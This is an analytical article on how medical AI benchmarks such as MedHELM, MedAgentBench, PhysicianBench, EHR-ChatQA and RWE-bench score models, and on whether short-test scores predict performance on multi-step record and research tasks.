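| Research quality | As above | MedHallu | Decide whether an answer contains invented facts |
| Research enrolment | Match patients to studies, track recruitment | N2C2-CT | Read a note and decide whether the patient qualifies for a trial |

In five of the six, the answer is a single letter or digit. None of them requires a model to estimate a treatment's effect or to use one result in the next step. Deciding whether a patient qualifies for a trial resembles cohort selection, but the model judges one patient at a time, with the relevant note already in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues had to work out where the database stored the information and then apply their criteria to 11,263 patients.

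EHRSQL comes closest to research on a database. The model gets a description of the tables and a question, such as how many patients received a certain drug twice in the past year, and must reply with only a query. The nine models scored between 0.07 and 0.32, by far their worst results in the research assistance category. DeepSeek R1, which tied for first place in the suite overall, scored 0.08. It still averaged 0.70 for the category because its average on the other five benchmarks was 0.83.

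These low scores may understate what the same models could do as agents. The model never sees the data and cannot run its query, so one misspelled column name is enough to make it fail. An agent would get an error message and could try again. So short tests can be harder than real work in some ways, as well as easier in others.

### The mean win rate

MedHELM ranks models by mean win rate. On each benchmark, a model's win rate is the share of its rivals that it equals or beats, and the mean win rate is the average over all benchmarks. With M models and B benchmarks,

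mean win rate = (1 ÷ B) × sum over all benchmarks of [rivals equalled or beaten ÷ (M − 1)].

This avoids averaging percentages, jury ratings and other scores that mean different things, but it discards the size of each win or loss. The invented example below has three models and one benchmark per category.

| Category | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
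| Notes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Decision support | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Administration | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Research | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| **Mean win rate** | **0.80** | **0.60** | **0.10** |
| **Mean score** | **0.68** | **0.75** | **0.70** |

Model A beats both rivals in four categories and neither in research, so its mean win rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.80. It ranks first because it beats model B by 0.01 in each of those four categories, although it is nearly useless for research and has the lowest mean score of the three. McKinney and colleagues identify this as a general limitation of suites, because an overall score can hide variation between tasks.

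The real results include a milder mismatch between overall ranking and research score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a mean win rate of 0.63, just behind the leaders' 0.66, and scored 0.66 on research assistance. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest mean win rate, 0.23, but scored 0.68 on research assistance. A research group choosing between the two by overall ranking would have picked the model with the slightly lower research score.

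A model's win rate also depends on which other models it is compared with. If weak models join the leaderboard, the strong models' win rates rise without any improvement in the models themselves. According to Good Judgment Open (2026), a forecasting site that ran a question on the leaderboard, GPT-5 led MedHELM in February 2026 with a win rate of 0.703. That figure isn't comparable with DeepSeek R1's 0.66, which was calculated among the original nine models.

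Bedi, Cui and colleagues run into a similar problem when they compare models' percentiles in MedHELM with those in LM Arena, a general ranking based on users' votes. LM Arena ranked 224 models, many of them weak, while MedHELM ranked nine strong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th percentile in LM Arena and the 44th in MedHELM, and the paper treats this drop as a large loss of ability in medicine. But sixth place out of nine is the 44th percentile however good the nine are, and among the six models that the comparison covers, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell only from fourth place to sixth.

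#### Medmarks

A later suite, *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), tests 61 models on 30 public benchmarks. Anyone can rerun it, unlike the parts of MedHELM that use private datasets, but public questions are more likely to have appeared in models' training data. *Medmarks* counts a tie as half a win and weights each benchmark by the logarithm of its number of questions, so a set of 12,800 questions counts about twice as much as a set of 100.

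They rank models separately on tasks with a definite answer and free-text tasks graded by LLM judges. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the definite answers but eighth of the 12 models they list for free text. GPT-5.2 came fifth on the definite answers and first on free text. Part of this difference could come from judges favouring models from their own developer, since an OpenAI model was one of the two judges on most free-text tasks. However, the other judge was often a Gemini model, which should have helped Gemini 3 Pro Preview. So a ranking may not carry over even from one kind of short test to another.

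Some of these tests are hard. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with about ten options each, the average model scored 24%. The suite also includes AgentClinic and MedAgentBench, in which models work in several steps, but Warner and colleagues acknowledge that it is still weighted heavily towards single-turn questions.

### Whether short-test scores predict multi-step performance

Longer tasks can lower models' scores, change their ranking, or both. Lower scores matter to a hospital that wants to know whether any model is good enough, but not to one that only wants to pick the best model, as long as the ranking stays the same.

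Scores can be expected to drop somewhat between single steps and whole studies because errors accumulate. Suppose a study takes 20 steps, and a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole study correctly in 0.95^20, or 36%, of attempts. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 67%. The models rank in the same order as on single steps, but the gap between them grows from 3 percentage points to 31. Real agents are less predictable because they can notice and fix some of their mistakes. An agent that is good at this could outperform one that makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

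#### The same cases in both forms

The most direct evidence comes from studies that present the same cases as a short test and as a multi-step task. In an early example, AgentClinic (2024), Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues turned MedQA questions into simulated consultations. The model under test played the doctor, and other language models played the patient and supplied test results on request. Diagnostic accuracy fell sharply, in the worst cases to less than a tenth of the model's MedQA score. MedQA scores also only weakly predicted accuracy in the consultations, which suggests that the models' ranking changed too. But the consultations removed the answer options, so some of the fall may have come from having to name a diagnosis without them.

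Paul Hager and colleagues avoided that problem in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study. They used the records of 2,400 patients in MIMIC-IV who had one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. In one version of the test, the model received all the findings at once and named the diagnosis. In the other, it began with the patient's history and had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans itself. Neither version was multiple-choice. Three models took both versions, with these average accuracies.

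| Model | All findings supplied | Model requests the findings | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 11.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 13.3 |

Every model lost more than 11 points, but their ranking stayed the same. Scores from the short version alone would have overstated how well these models diagnose patients, but would still have shown which was best. However, the comparison covers only three models, all derived from Llama 2, so they may share the same weaknesses. They are also long obsolete, and newer models are much better at requesting information through tools.

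*SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* by a Microsoft team, is a more demanding test of the same skill. The agent receives a brief summary of a difficult case and can ask questions or order tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case report and provides the results. If the report doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because a refusal could reveal to the agent that the real doctors never needed the test. An LLM judge rates the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests, since an agent that orders everything would otherwise have an advantage.

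In a 2025 preprint of the SDBench study, o3 diagnosed 79% of the cases correctly and GPT-4o 49%, while physicians working without reference material averaged 20%. o3 had also scored far higher than GPT-4o on HealthBench, which tests single replies. This is mild evidence that rankings can carry over when the difference between models is large. SDBench has no version in which the agent receives the whole case at once, so its results can't show how much the step-by-step format lowers accuracy.

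#### From diagnosis to research

No published study appears to report a correlation between models' exam scores and their scores on research tasks. Even a perfect match between exam scores and scores on step-by-step diagnosis would not show that exam scores predict research performance, because a research agent writes code to process thousands of records rather than asking for findings about one patient.

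Three open models appear in both Medmarks and RWE-bench, where agents repeat published studies using the MIMIC-IV database, so their scores can be roughly compared. The table gives each model's win rate on the Medmarks tasks with definite answers and the share of studies it completed successfully in Li and colleagues' tests, where all three used the same scaffold.

| Model | Medmarks win rate | RWE-bench success rate |
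|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.62 | 29.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.59 | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.53–0.56, depending on the version | 6.2% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B is the weakest of the three models on both short tasks and research, and the other two score too closely on RWE-bench to rank. But one could not have predicted from the win rates that Qwen3-30B-A3B would complete only about a fifth as many studies as the others. It is also by far the smallest of the three, and size may matter more for long coding tasks than for medical questions. Three models are also too few for a meaningful correlation.

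The choice of scaffold makes it even harder to predict these results from exam scores. GPT-4.1 completed 30.9% of the studies with one scaffold and 1.2% with another. An exam tests the model without a scaffold, so its score could not have predicted both results.

Medically fine-tuned models, which developers train further on medical material, are the clearest warning that gains on short tests may not carry over to long tasks. The extra training usually helps on short tests. Warner and colleagues found that Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for the general model it was built from, and most of the other medical models they tested also beat their base models. Li and colleagues tried medically fine-tuned models on RWE-bench, but most could not sustain the long coding tasks, and the team left them out of the evaluation.

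Li and colleagues don't name these models or give scores, so the cause is uncertain. Training on medical questions may have weakened the models' ability to write code or follow long instructions. Or the base models may have been too small or too old for such tasks, in which case the medical training did no harm. Comparing each model with its own base on RWE-bench would settle this. Until someone does, a medical model's lead on exam questions is no reason to prefer it for database research.

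## Agents working inside a patient-record system

A test in a record system gives the agent only an instruction and access to a patient's chart, whereas most tasks in MedHELM and Medmarks are self-contained. In some of these tests the agent can also change the chart, for example by prescribing a drug or ordering a scan. After the run, a program can check whether the prescription exists and whether the dose is right, which gives a more definite result than grading prose.

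Many of these tests connect the agent to the records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard supported by large hospital-software vendors such as Epic and Oracle Health. A FHIR chart consists of linked records called resources, each with a fixed type. An Observation holds one laboratory result or vital sign, a Condition holds a diagnosis, a MedicationRequest is a prescription, and a ServiceRequest is an order for a test or a referral. Software reads resources with a GET request and creates them with a POST request, the same commands a web browser uses to load a page and submit a form. Because hospitals share the standard, an agent that works on a test server could in principle connect to a real one.

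*PatientFlowSynth*, a set of 18,000 tasks on the charts of 225 patients, tests for errors that agents make even after finding the right resource (*PatientFlowSynth* (2026)). For example, when asked whether a patient received a vaccine at the last completed visit, an agent may ignore the status field and pick a visit that never took place, or report that there was no vaccine after searching only part of the chart. Guidance on visit status raised the share of fully correct answers but lowered agreement with the answer key on when a chart holds too little evidence to decide.

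### MedAgentBench

In 2025, Yixing Jiang and colleagues at Stanford published MedAgentBench, the first widely used benchmark for agents working inside a patient-record system. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which follow ten templates. Its patient-record server holds the profiles of 100 patients, with more than 700,000 data entries.

The table applies one template to two cases. *MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, reports the run with the normal potassium level. The case with the low level is invented and uses the template's dosing rule of 10 milliequivalents (mEq) of potassium for every 0.1 below 3.5.

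| Stage | Normal potassium | Low potassium |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Check the latest potassium level. If it is low, order a replacement dose and pair the order with a blood test at 8 am the next day | The same |
| Request | GET the patient's Observations with the code for serum potassium | The same |
| Returned record | 4.1 mmol/L | 3.2 mmol/L |
| Action | Order nothing and report 4.1 | POST a MedicationRequest for 30 mEq and a ServiceRequest for the blood test |
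| Check | The answer is right and there are no new orders | Both orders have the right patient, codes, dose and time |

When the potassium level was normal, the agent often failed by ordering the blood test anyway. It treated "pair this order" as a separate instruction that applied at any potassium level. Chen and colleagues concede that a person could misread it too.

When MedAgentBench came out, the best of 12 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues then reached 91.0% with GPT-4.1, mostly by improving the scaffold. The original agent had to write its own web requests and often made syntax errors, so they gave the new agent a ready-made tool for each type of request. They also added a calculator, a tool that formats the final answer, and a longer prompt. One line of the prompt explains how to read instructions of the form "If X, then do Y, and also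 do Z", which the potassium task uses.

With a memory, the agent reached 98.0%. For a sample of its failures, a model compared the agent's answer with the expected one and wrote a short note, which was added to the prompt for later tasks. One note concerns a template in which the agent must order a new HbA1c test (a measure of long-term blood sugar) if the last result is more than a year old. The instruction doesn't cover patients who have never had the test, and under the note, the agent should treat them as overdue. Knowing this benchmark convention requires no medical skill, so the rise from 91% to 98% is weak evidence of better clinical judgement. The memory may well be useful in practice, though, because a new hospital employee also has to learn such conventions.

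Chen and colleagues also tested the agent on 300 new tasks that its developer had not seen, and it completed 88.67% of them. Some failures came from unfamiliarity with record systems. When asked to discontinue a duplicate heparin order, the agent did not resend the prescription with the status "cancelled", as the system required. In another task, it stopped one ondansetron order but missed a second that appeared only as free text. Other failures came from the scoring. When a patient had no heart-rate readings for either of two periods, the agent answered −1 once, but the scorer required −1 twice.

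The latest scores are so close that MedAgentBench hardly separates the leading models. According to R&D World, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.3%. *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) reports 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. The team's own medical model, also called Cura 1T, scored 94.0%, a lead over Opus 4.8 of about one task in 300. They built it from the open model Kimi-K2.6, which scored 84.7%. Kimi-K2.6 often chose the right action but sent an order that the server rejected because a field was missing or a code was wrong. The team therefore trained Cura 1T on invented cases that required the same kinds of order, and its improvement over Kimi-K2.6 comes largely from filling in forms correctly.

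### PhysicianBench

Most MedAgentBench tasks take one or a few steps. The 100 tasks in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) are much longer and require 27 tool calls on average. The researchers started from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the chart and replies with advice. From 185 candidate cases, they kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data. The tasks span 21 specialties, and the agent acts sometimes as the specialist and sometimes as another doctor.

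The charts come from real patients. To protect the patients' privacy, the team shifted dates, altered laboratory values within plausible limits, removed some diagnoses, added irrelevant ones, and had a language model rewrite the notes. Any of these changes could make a chart contradict the expected answer, so the physicians' review matters more here than for an exam question.

Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. For each task, a reviewer spent about 20 minutes checking whether the instruction was clear, the medical reasoning was sound, the recommendations were safe, and the chart was consistent with the solution. A language model then turned the comments into edits, and physicians approved or rejected each one. Tasks needed at least two rounds of review on average. Eight of the eleven reviewers worked in internal medicine, so they must often have judged cases outside their specialty. Liu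 and colleagues reply that a specialist had already answered every original case, and that the reviewers only had to confirm that the task stayed faithful to that answer. This is reasonable, but the answer key therefore usually reflects one specialist's opinion, and another specialist might have advised something different.

#### Checkpoints

The scorer divides each task into checkpoints, 670 across all tasks. Some are simple enough for a program to check by searching the server for an order with the right drug, dose and frequency, ignoring anything dated before the task began. For others, a program calculates the right value from the chart, a language model finds the corresponding value in the agent's note, and the program compares the two. A language model grades the rest against a rubric. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every checkpoint.

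One task concerns a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands produce too little cortisol. She takes hydrocortisone to replace it but still reports fatigue, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. Liu and colleagues list the six checkpoints on the benchmark's project page.

| Checkpoint | Category | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of the condition, the current doses, the hormone levels and the recent vital signs | Data retrieval | Program and language model |
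| Recognise that the dose is at the low end, and that the condition is secondary | Clinical reasoning | LLM judge |
| Propose new morning and evening doses | Clinical reasoning | LLM judge |
| Order a cardiology referral | Action | Program |
| Say what to do if the symptoms persist | Clinical reasoning | LLM judge |
| Write a complete plan without unsafe advice | Documentation | LLM judge |

Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 tool calls and passed two of the six. It found a note with a diagnosis of secondary adrenal insufficiency caused by steroid eye drops and opioids. But it concluded from a high renin level that the patient had the primary form, in which the adrenal glands are diseased, and recommended fludrocortisone. Patients with the secondary form don't need this drug, which can raise blood pressure. The model carried the wrong diagnosis into the written plan.

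The agent also failed to order the cardiology referral, which Liu and colleagues classify as an action that it described but never carried out. But the agent's closing summary recommends a referral only if the patient's blood pressure stays uncontrolled. Not placing the order was consistent with that plan, so the failure looks more like a difference in clinical judgement than a forgotten step. A program that checks the record can detect that an order is missing, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

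A check of the final record can also miss harm along the way. An agent that ordered three unnecessary scans along with the right one might still pass if the program checked only for the right one. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) argues that benchmarks should assess the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output.

#### Results

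Liu and colleagues gave 12 models the same simple scaffold and ran each of them three times on every task.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all three runs | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9% | 22.3 |
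| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7% | 6% | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 2% | 28.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7% | 1% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 30.4 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 16.7 |

GPT-5.5 could have done most of its work correctly and still solved only 46.3% of the tasks, because a task counts as solved only if the agent passes every checkpoint. With 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that had an independent 89% chance of passing each one would solve 46% of the tasks. The paper gives no score for physicians on the same tasks, so it is unclear how many a doctor would solve under this strict rule.

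GPT-5.5 solved 28% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success, it would have solved only about 10% in all three. The actual figure is higher because the tasks differ in difficulty. The published figures are consistent with 28 tasks solved three times, 21 twice, 13 once and 38 never, so success depended on the run for about a third of the tasks. This breakdown has 62 tasks solved at least once, but the paper reports 57.4%, apparently an estimate from each task's success rate instead of a count.

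#### Causes of failure

On average, 50% of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 19% actions, 18% documentation and 12% data retrieval. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. But these percentages aren't adjusted for the number of checkpoints in each category. Three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning. If that proportion is typical, half of all failures would be reasoning failures even if agents were no worse at reasoning than at anything else.

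In the closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion, so the misdiagnosis in the adrenal task is unusual. More often they left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Most failed actions were orders that the agent mentioned in its note but never placed. Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by saying a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that the chart listed.

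GPT-5.5 made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its more thorough search explains part of its lead. But searching more can't be enough by itself, because Kimi-K2.6 made slightly more calls than GPT-5.5 and solved barely a third as many tasks.

Three models have scores on both MedAgentBench, as reported by Chen, Qi and colleagues, and PhysicianBench.

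| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% |

Of the three models, Gemini scored highest on short tasks and lowest on long ones. The two teams used different scaffolds, and Gemini may have worked poorly with one of them. But a simple technical fault is less likely because Gemini made about 30 calls per task on PhysicianBench, and its failures were spread over the four categories much like those of other models. A high score on short tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on long ones, even in the same kind of record system.

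The scores from May 2026 probably understate what agents can do now, because all 12 models have newer successors. On *HealthAgentBench* (2026), for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all six tasks that involved answering questions from records, but only four of eight that involved finding errors in them.

Other benchmarks use more realistic settings. *CHI-Bench* (2026) covers administrative work such as prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a treatment in advance. The agent has to follow long policy documents and can't undo some of its steps. The Stanford group behind PhysicianBench has also released a preview of a record system that agents operate by mouse and keyboard. HealthRex's *SimEHR* points out that requests through an interface such as FHIR return neatly formatted data, while a doctor has to find the right tab, read scanned reports and sign orders rather than leave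 them as drafts.

### EHR-ChatQA

MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench give the agent detailed instructions, but people who want data from a hospital database are usually less precise. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) identifies two common problems in the query logs of a large medical centre. Users make vague requests, such as asking for "recent labs" without specifying which tests or how recent. They also use terms that aren't in the database, such as the brand name Lopressor for a drug listed as metoprolol tartrate.

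Their benchmark, EHR-ChatQA, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and tests whether an agent can resolve both problems in conversation. It has 366 tasks on small public samples of MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database of intensive-care records from several US hospitals. Models have often memorized the table names in these databases, so the team renamed every table and column. The agent has to explore the database with search tools before it can write a correct query in SQL, the standard database language.

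A second language model plays the user. It is given the user's goal but not the database's contents, and it begins with a deliberately vague question. In one type of task, the user adds conditions step by step, for example by asking first about patients with diabetes and then only about those without a recent HbA1c test. In the other type, the user changes the goal in response to what the agent finds. For example, the user might ask about Lipitor, learn that the patient has no record of it, and then ask about the generic equivalent without naming it. The agent must identify this as atorvastatin, either unaided or by looking it up.

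The simulated user sometimes makes mistakes, such as ending the conversation before mentioning every condition. A third model checks each finished conversation, and the team reruns any in which the simulated user did not follow its instructions. For the remaining runs, a program compares the agent's answer with the answer key.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The table shows four of the seven models.

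| Model | Added conditions: average | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Changed goals: average | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% | 57.7% | 35.8% | 66.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% | 30.0% | 65.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 87.1% | 35.3% | 28.5% | 53.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.7% | 87.4% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 50.0% | 2.5% |

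If a task counts as solved only when the agent succeeds on every run, o4-mini's score falls from 81.3% to 57.7% on the first type of task and from 35.8% to 7.5% on the second. On the second type, GPT-4o has a lower average than o4-mini but solves nine of the 80 tasks on every run, compared with six for o4-mini. That difference is too small to show that GPT-4o is more reliable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be different for newer ones.

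The requirement gets stricter with every added run, so five-run figures from EHR-ChatQA and three-run figures from PhysicianBench are not comparable. For someone who asks a question once, the average better estimates the chance that the answer is right. The five-run figure estimates how many questions the agent can handle however the user phrases them. Lee and colleagues set the agents' temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness from the agents' output, and attribute the variation between runs to the simulated user's wording.

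A review of failed conversations by o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed that, among tasks an agent failed every time, 52% of the failures came from not finding all the relevant database terms, such as a drug's brand names or the abbreviation "wbc" for white blood cells. Query errors accounted for another 26%. Among tasks an agent solved only sometimes, 75% of the failures were query errors, typically because the agent forgot an earlier condition. For example, a user might ask about patients with diabetes and then ask how many of those were over 65. The agent could answer correctly with one phrasing but, with a slightly different one, count everyone over 65 in the database.

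Running the agent several times and comparing the answers would expose many of these inconsistent errors. It would help less with the 34% of changed-goal tasks that o4-mini never solved, especially if the agent missed the same database terms on every run.

### From patient records to a study

Counting diabetes patients who lack an HbA1c test is similar to selecting a study cohort, and an agent that forgets a condition could make the same mistake when choosing patients for a study. But in EHR-ChatQA the user eventually supplies every criterion, and the task ends once the agent retrieves the answer. In the albumin study, Zhou and colleagues had to choose the criteria themselves, and they had more work to do after selecting the patients. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) mentions a related benchmark, EHR-Complex, with questions about whole populations in MIMIC-IV that require SQL or Python.

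The agents in MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench work on one patient at a time, and their tools would make a study of many patients impractical. PhysicianBench cuts off any search result after 10,000 characters and stops the agent after 100 turns, while Chen, Postelnik and colleagues limited each search to 200 records. Screening thousands of sepsis patients, as Zhou and colleagues did, would far exceed these limits. PhysicianBench also provides no way to run statistical code, so an agent could not match patients or calculate a confidence interval even if it could collect their data.

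This way of checking answers doesn't transfer to research either. A scorer can check a prescription for 30 mEq of potassium by finding it in the record and comparing the dose with the dosing rule. But no entry in MIMIC-IV shows how many days of survival early albumin adds, so the scorer needs a reference result from outside the database, such as a published one.

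## Repeating a published study in a hospital database

RWE-bench, which Li and colleagues released in March 2026, has 162 tasks, each based on a published MIMIC-IV study. The agent gets the study's methods and access to the database, but not the findings. It has to select the patients, run the analysis and report its results, which a program compares with those in the paper.

### From 1,374 articles to 162 tasks

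Li and colleagues searched PubMed in summer 2025 for observational studies that used MIMIC-IV and retrieved 1,374 articles. They kept open-access articles that used version 2.2 of the database and had one of three standard designs. A cohort study follows groups of patients over time, a case-control study compares patients who had an outcome with patients who did not, and a cross-sectional study looks at patients at a single point in time. They dropped reviews and papers that only developed a model. Of the remaining 165 articles, they excluded three whose extracted results had no usable effect ratio or p-value, leaving 162. Sepsis is the most common condition, with 31 studies.

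The team then turned each article into a protocol. A language model summarised the introduction as background and objective. The team kept the methods sections almost unchanged, but read each one and removed or masked anything that revealed a result, cut irrelevant details, and added formulas or supplementary files that the analysis needed. Most of the articles follow STROBE, a reporting guideline that separates methods from results, so there was usually little to remove.

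A language model made the questions by replacing each numerical result in the abstract with a blank. Li and colleagues illustrate the next step with *Prognostic Value of Serum Albumin Level in Critically Ill Patients*, a study of albumin already in the blood, not albumin given as a treatment, in 18,353 patients in MIMIC-IV. Patients with less than 30 grams per litre had higher odds of dying in intensive care (odds ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.36) and of dying at any point in the hospital stay (odds ratio 1.51, 1.37 to 1.66).

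The sentence still shows that low albumin was associated with higher risks, even with the numbers blanked out. Li and colleagues therefore ask a multiple-choice question before each main result. Here, the agent must choose how low albumin was associated with death in intensive care and in hospital. The options are lower risks of both, higher risks of both, no independent association with either, or a lower risk in intensive care but a higher one in hospital. The agent sees the sentence with the blanks only after choosing correctly.

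To guard further against leaks, they left out subgroup analyses and other secondary results, which often reveal the main one. They also twice had a language model try to fill in the blanks from the protocol alone, and corrected the protocol where necessary.

These precautions don't stop a model from using what it already knows. Low albumin is a well-known sign of severe illness, so a model with some medical knowledge could choose "higher risks of both" without opening the database. Li and colleagues publish no scores for models that answer without the database, so it is unclear how much guessing helps.

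### One run from start to finish

The agent gets a database with records of 299,712 patients and 73,181 intensive-care stays. It also gets tables of derived variables, which the team built with the public repository of MIMIC scripts, so common severity scores may already be computed. The agent works in R, the statistical language most of the original studies used. Its workspace has the usual statistical packages, a script that connects to the database and, for some tasks, a list of the relevant diagnosis codes.

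For the serum albumin study, the agent would first have to find the right laboratory code and each patient's albumin value at admission. It would then apply the exclusion criteria, divide the patients at 30 grams per litre, and count the deaths. Finally, it would fit a logistic regression that adjusts for the factors named in the protocol. Each step usually takes several attempts.

The submission tool rejects answers until the agent has saved a cohort file. This file is a table of all the patients the agent included, with the variables needed to check whether they were eligible. A language model later screened some of these files for ineligible patients.

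The agent then answers the questions in stages. A correct choice unlocks the blanks linked to it; after a wrong choice, those blanks stay locked and count as failures. The agent can submit only one answer to each question, so it cannot try options until one is accepted. A run ends when the agent declares the task finished, or after 100 steps or two hours.

An agent can also fail because its result fits none of the options. Suppose it finds that low albumin clearly raises the risk of death in hospital but has no significant association with death in intensive care. The agent might choose "higher risks of both" as the closest option and then fail on the intensive-care ratio, or choose another option and lose the chance to pass on either ratio.

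### How the answers are scored

For effect ratios, Li and colleagues use a measure called regulatory alignment. Let r be the published ratio and [l, u] its 95% confidence interval, and let r′ and [l′, u′] be the agent's. Then

RA = 1 if (r′ − 1)(r − 1) > 0 and [l′, u′] contains 1 exactly when [l, u] does; otherwise, RA = 0.

The product in the first condition is positive only when both ratios are above 1 or both are below it, meaning that the two analyses found an effect in the same direction. The second condition requires both results to be statistically significant or both to be non-significant. For p-values, the rule is the significance match:

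SM = 1 if p′ and p are both below 0.05, or neither is; otherwise SM = 0.

A task counts as a success only if the agent answers every multiple-choice question correctly and every ratio and p-value passes its rule. The success rate is

SR = (number of tasks in which every choice is correct, every RA = 1 and every SM = 1) ÷ 162.

The examples below apply the first rule to three possible answers for death in intensive care, where the published result is 1.20 (1.07 to 1.36). The first two answers are invented.

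| Answer | Same direction? | Same significance? | RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 (0.98 to 1.28) | Yes | No, the interval contains 1 | 0 |
| 2.9 (2.1 to 4.0) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 2.3 (2.1 to 2.6), with no adjustment for other factors | Yes | Yes | 1 |

The first answer fails even though its estimate of 1.12 is well inside the published interval. The second passes even though it reports a 190% increase in the odds of death instead of 20%. If the rule required the agent's estimate to fall inside the published interval, the first answer would pass and the second would fail.

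The third answer follows from the study's figures. In intensive care, 13.7% of the patients with low albumin died, compared with 6.4% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.3. Most of this difference disappeared when the published analysis adjusted for other differences between the two groups. An agent that skipped this adjustment would miss the main difficulty of the study but still pass.

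The rule can also be too strict when there is little or no effect. Among patients with cirrhosis, the same study found an odds ratio of 1.16 (0.91 to 1.49) for death in intensive care. An agent that reported 0.99 (0.78 to 1.26) would agree that there was no clear association but would fail because its estimate was below 1. RWE-bench would leave out this result because it comes from a subgroup analysis, but the same can happen with a main result.

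Regulatory alignment comes from research that compared observational studies with randomised trials. The two kinds of study have different patients, so researchers don't expect their numbers to match closely. In RWE-bench, the agent and the original researchers use the same database, so requiring a closer match seems reasonable.

The best argument for a lenient rule is that methods sections omit so many details. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, repeat the analyses in a 2014 social-science paper. Working from the methods alone, they matched the direction and significance of 69% and 78% of the estimates, but matched the odds ratio, test statistic and significance marker exactly in about 1% or fewer. With the original code, both agents matched everything. If this is typical, scoring by exact numbers would mostly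 measure how completely a paper describes its methods. A tolerance of, say, 10% would fall between the two extremes and would reject the unadjusted 2.3.

Patient counts, percentages and averages do not count directly toward the success rate, because Li and colleagues found no good general measure for them. An agent could therefore include a thousand too many patients and still succeed. If the albumin study by Zhou and colleagues were a task, the agent would have to choose the right direction and report a p-value below 0.05 for the survival gain, but it would not matter whether the reported gain was one day or ten.

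### Requiring every field to be right

The 162 tasks contain 366 multiple-choice questions, 313 ratios and 342 p-values, an average of 6.3 scored fields per task. If an agent had a 90% chance of getting each field right, independently of the others, it would succeed in 0.9^n of the tasks with n fields.

| Fields in the task | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 6 | 53% |
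| 9 | 39% |
| 12 | 28% |

An agent that gets 90% of fields right could therefore have a success rate of 39% if each task has nine fields.

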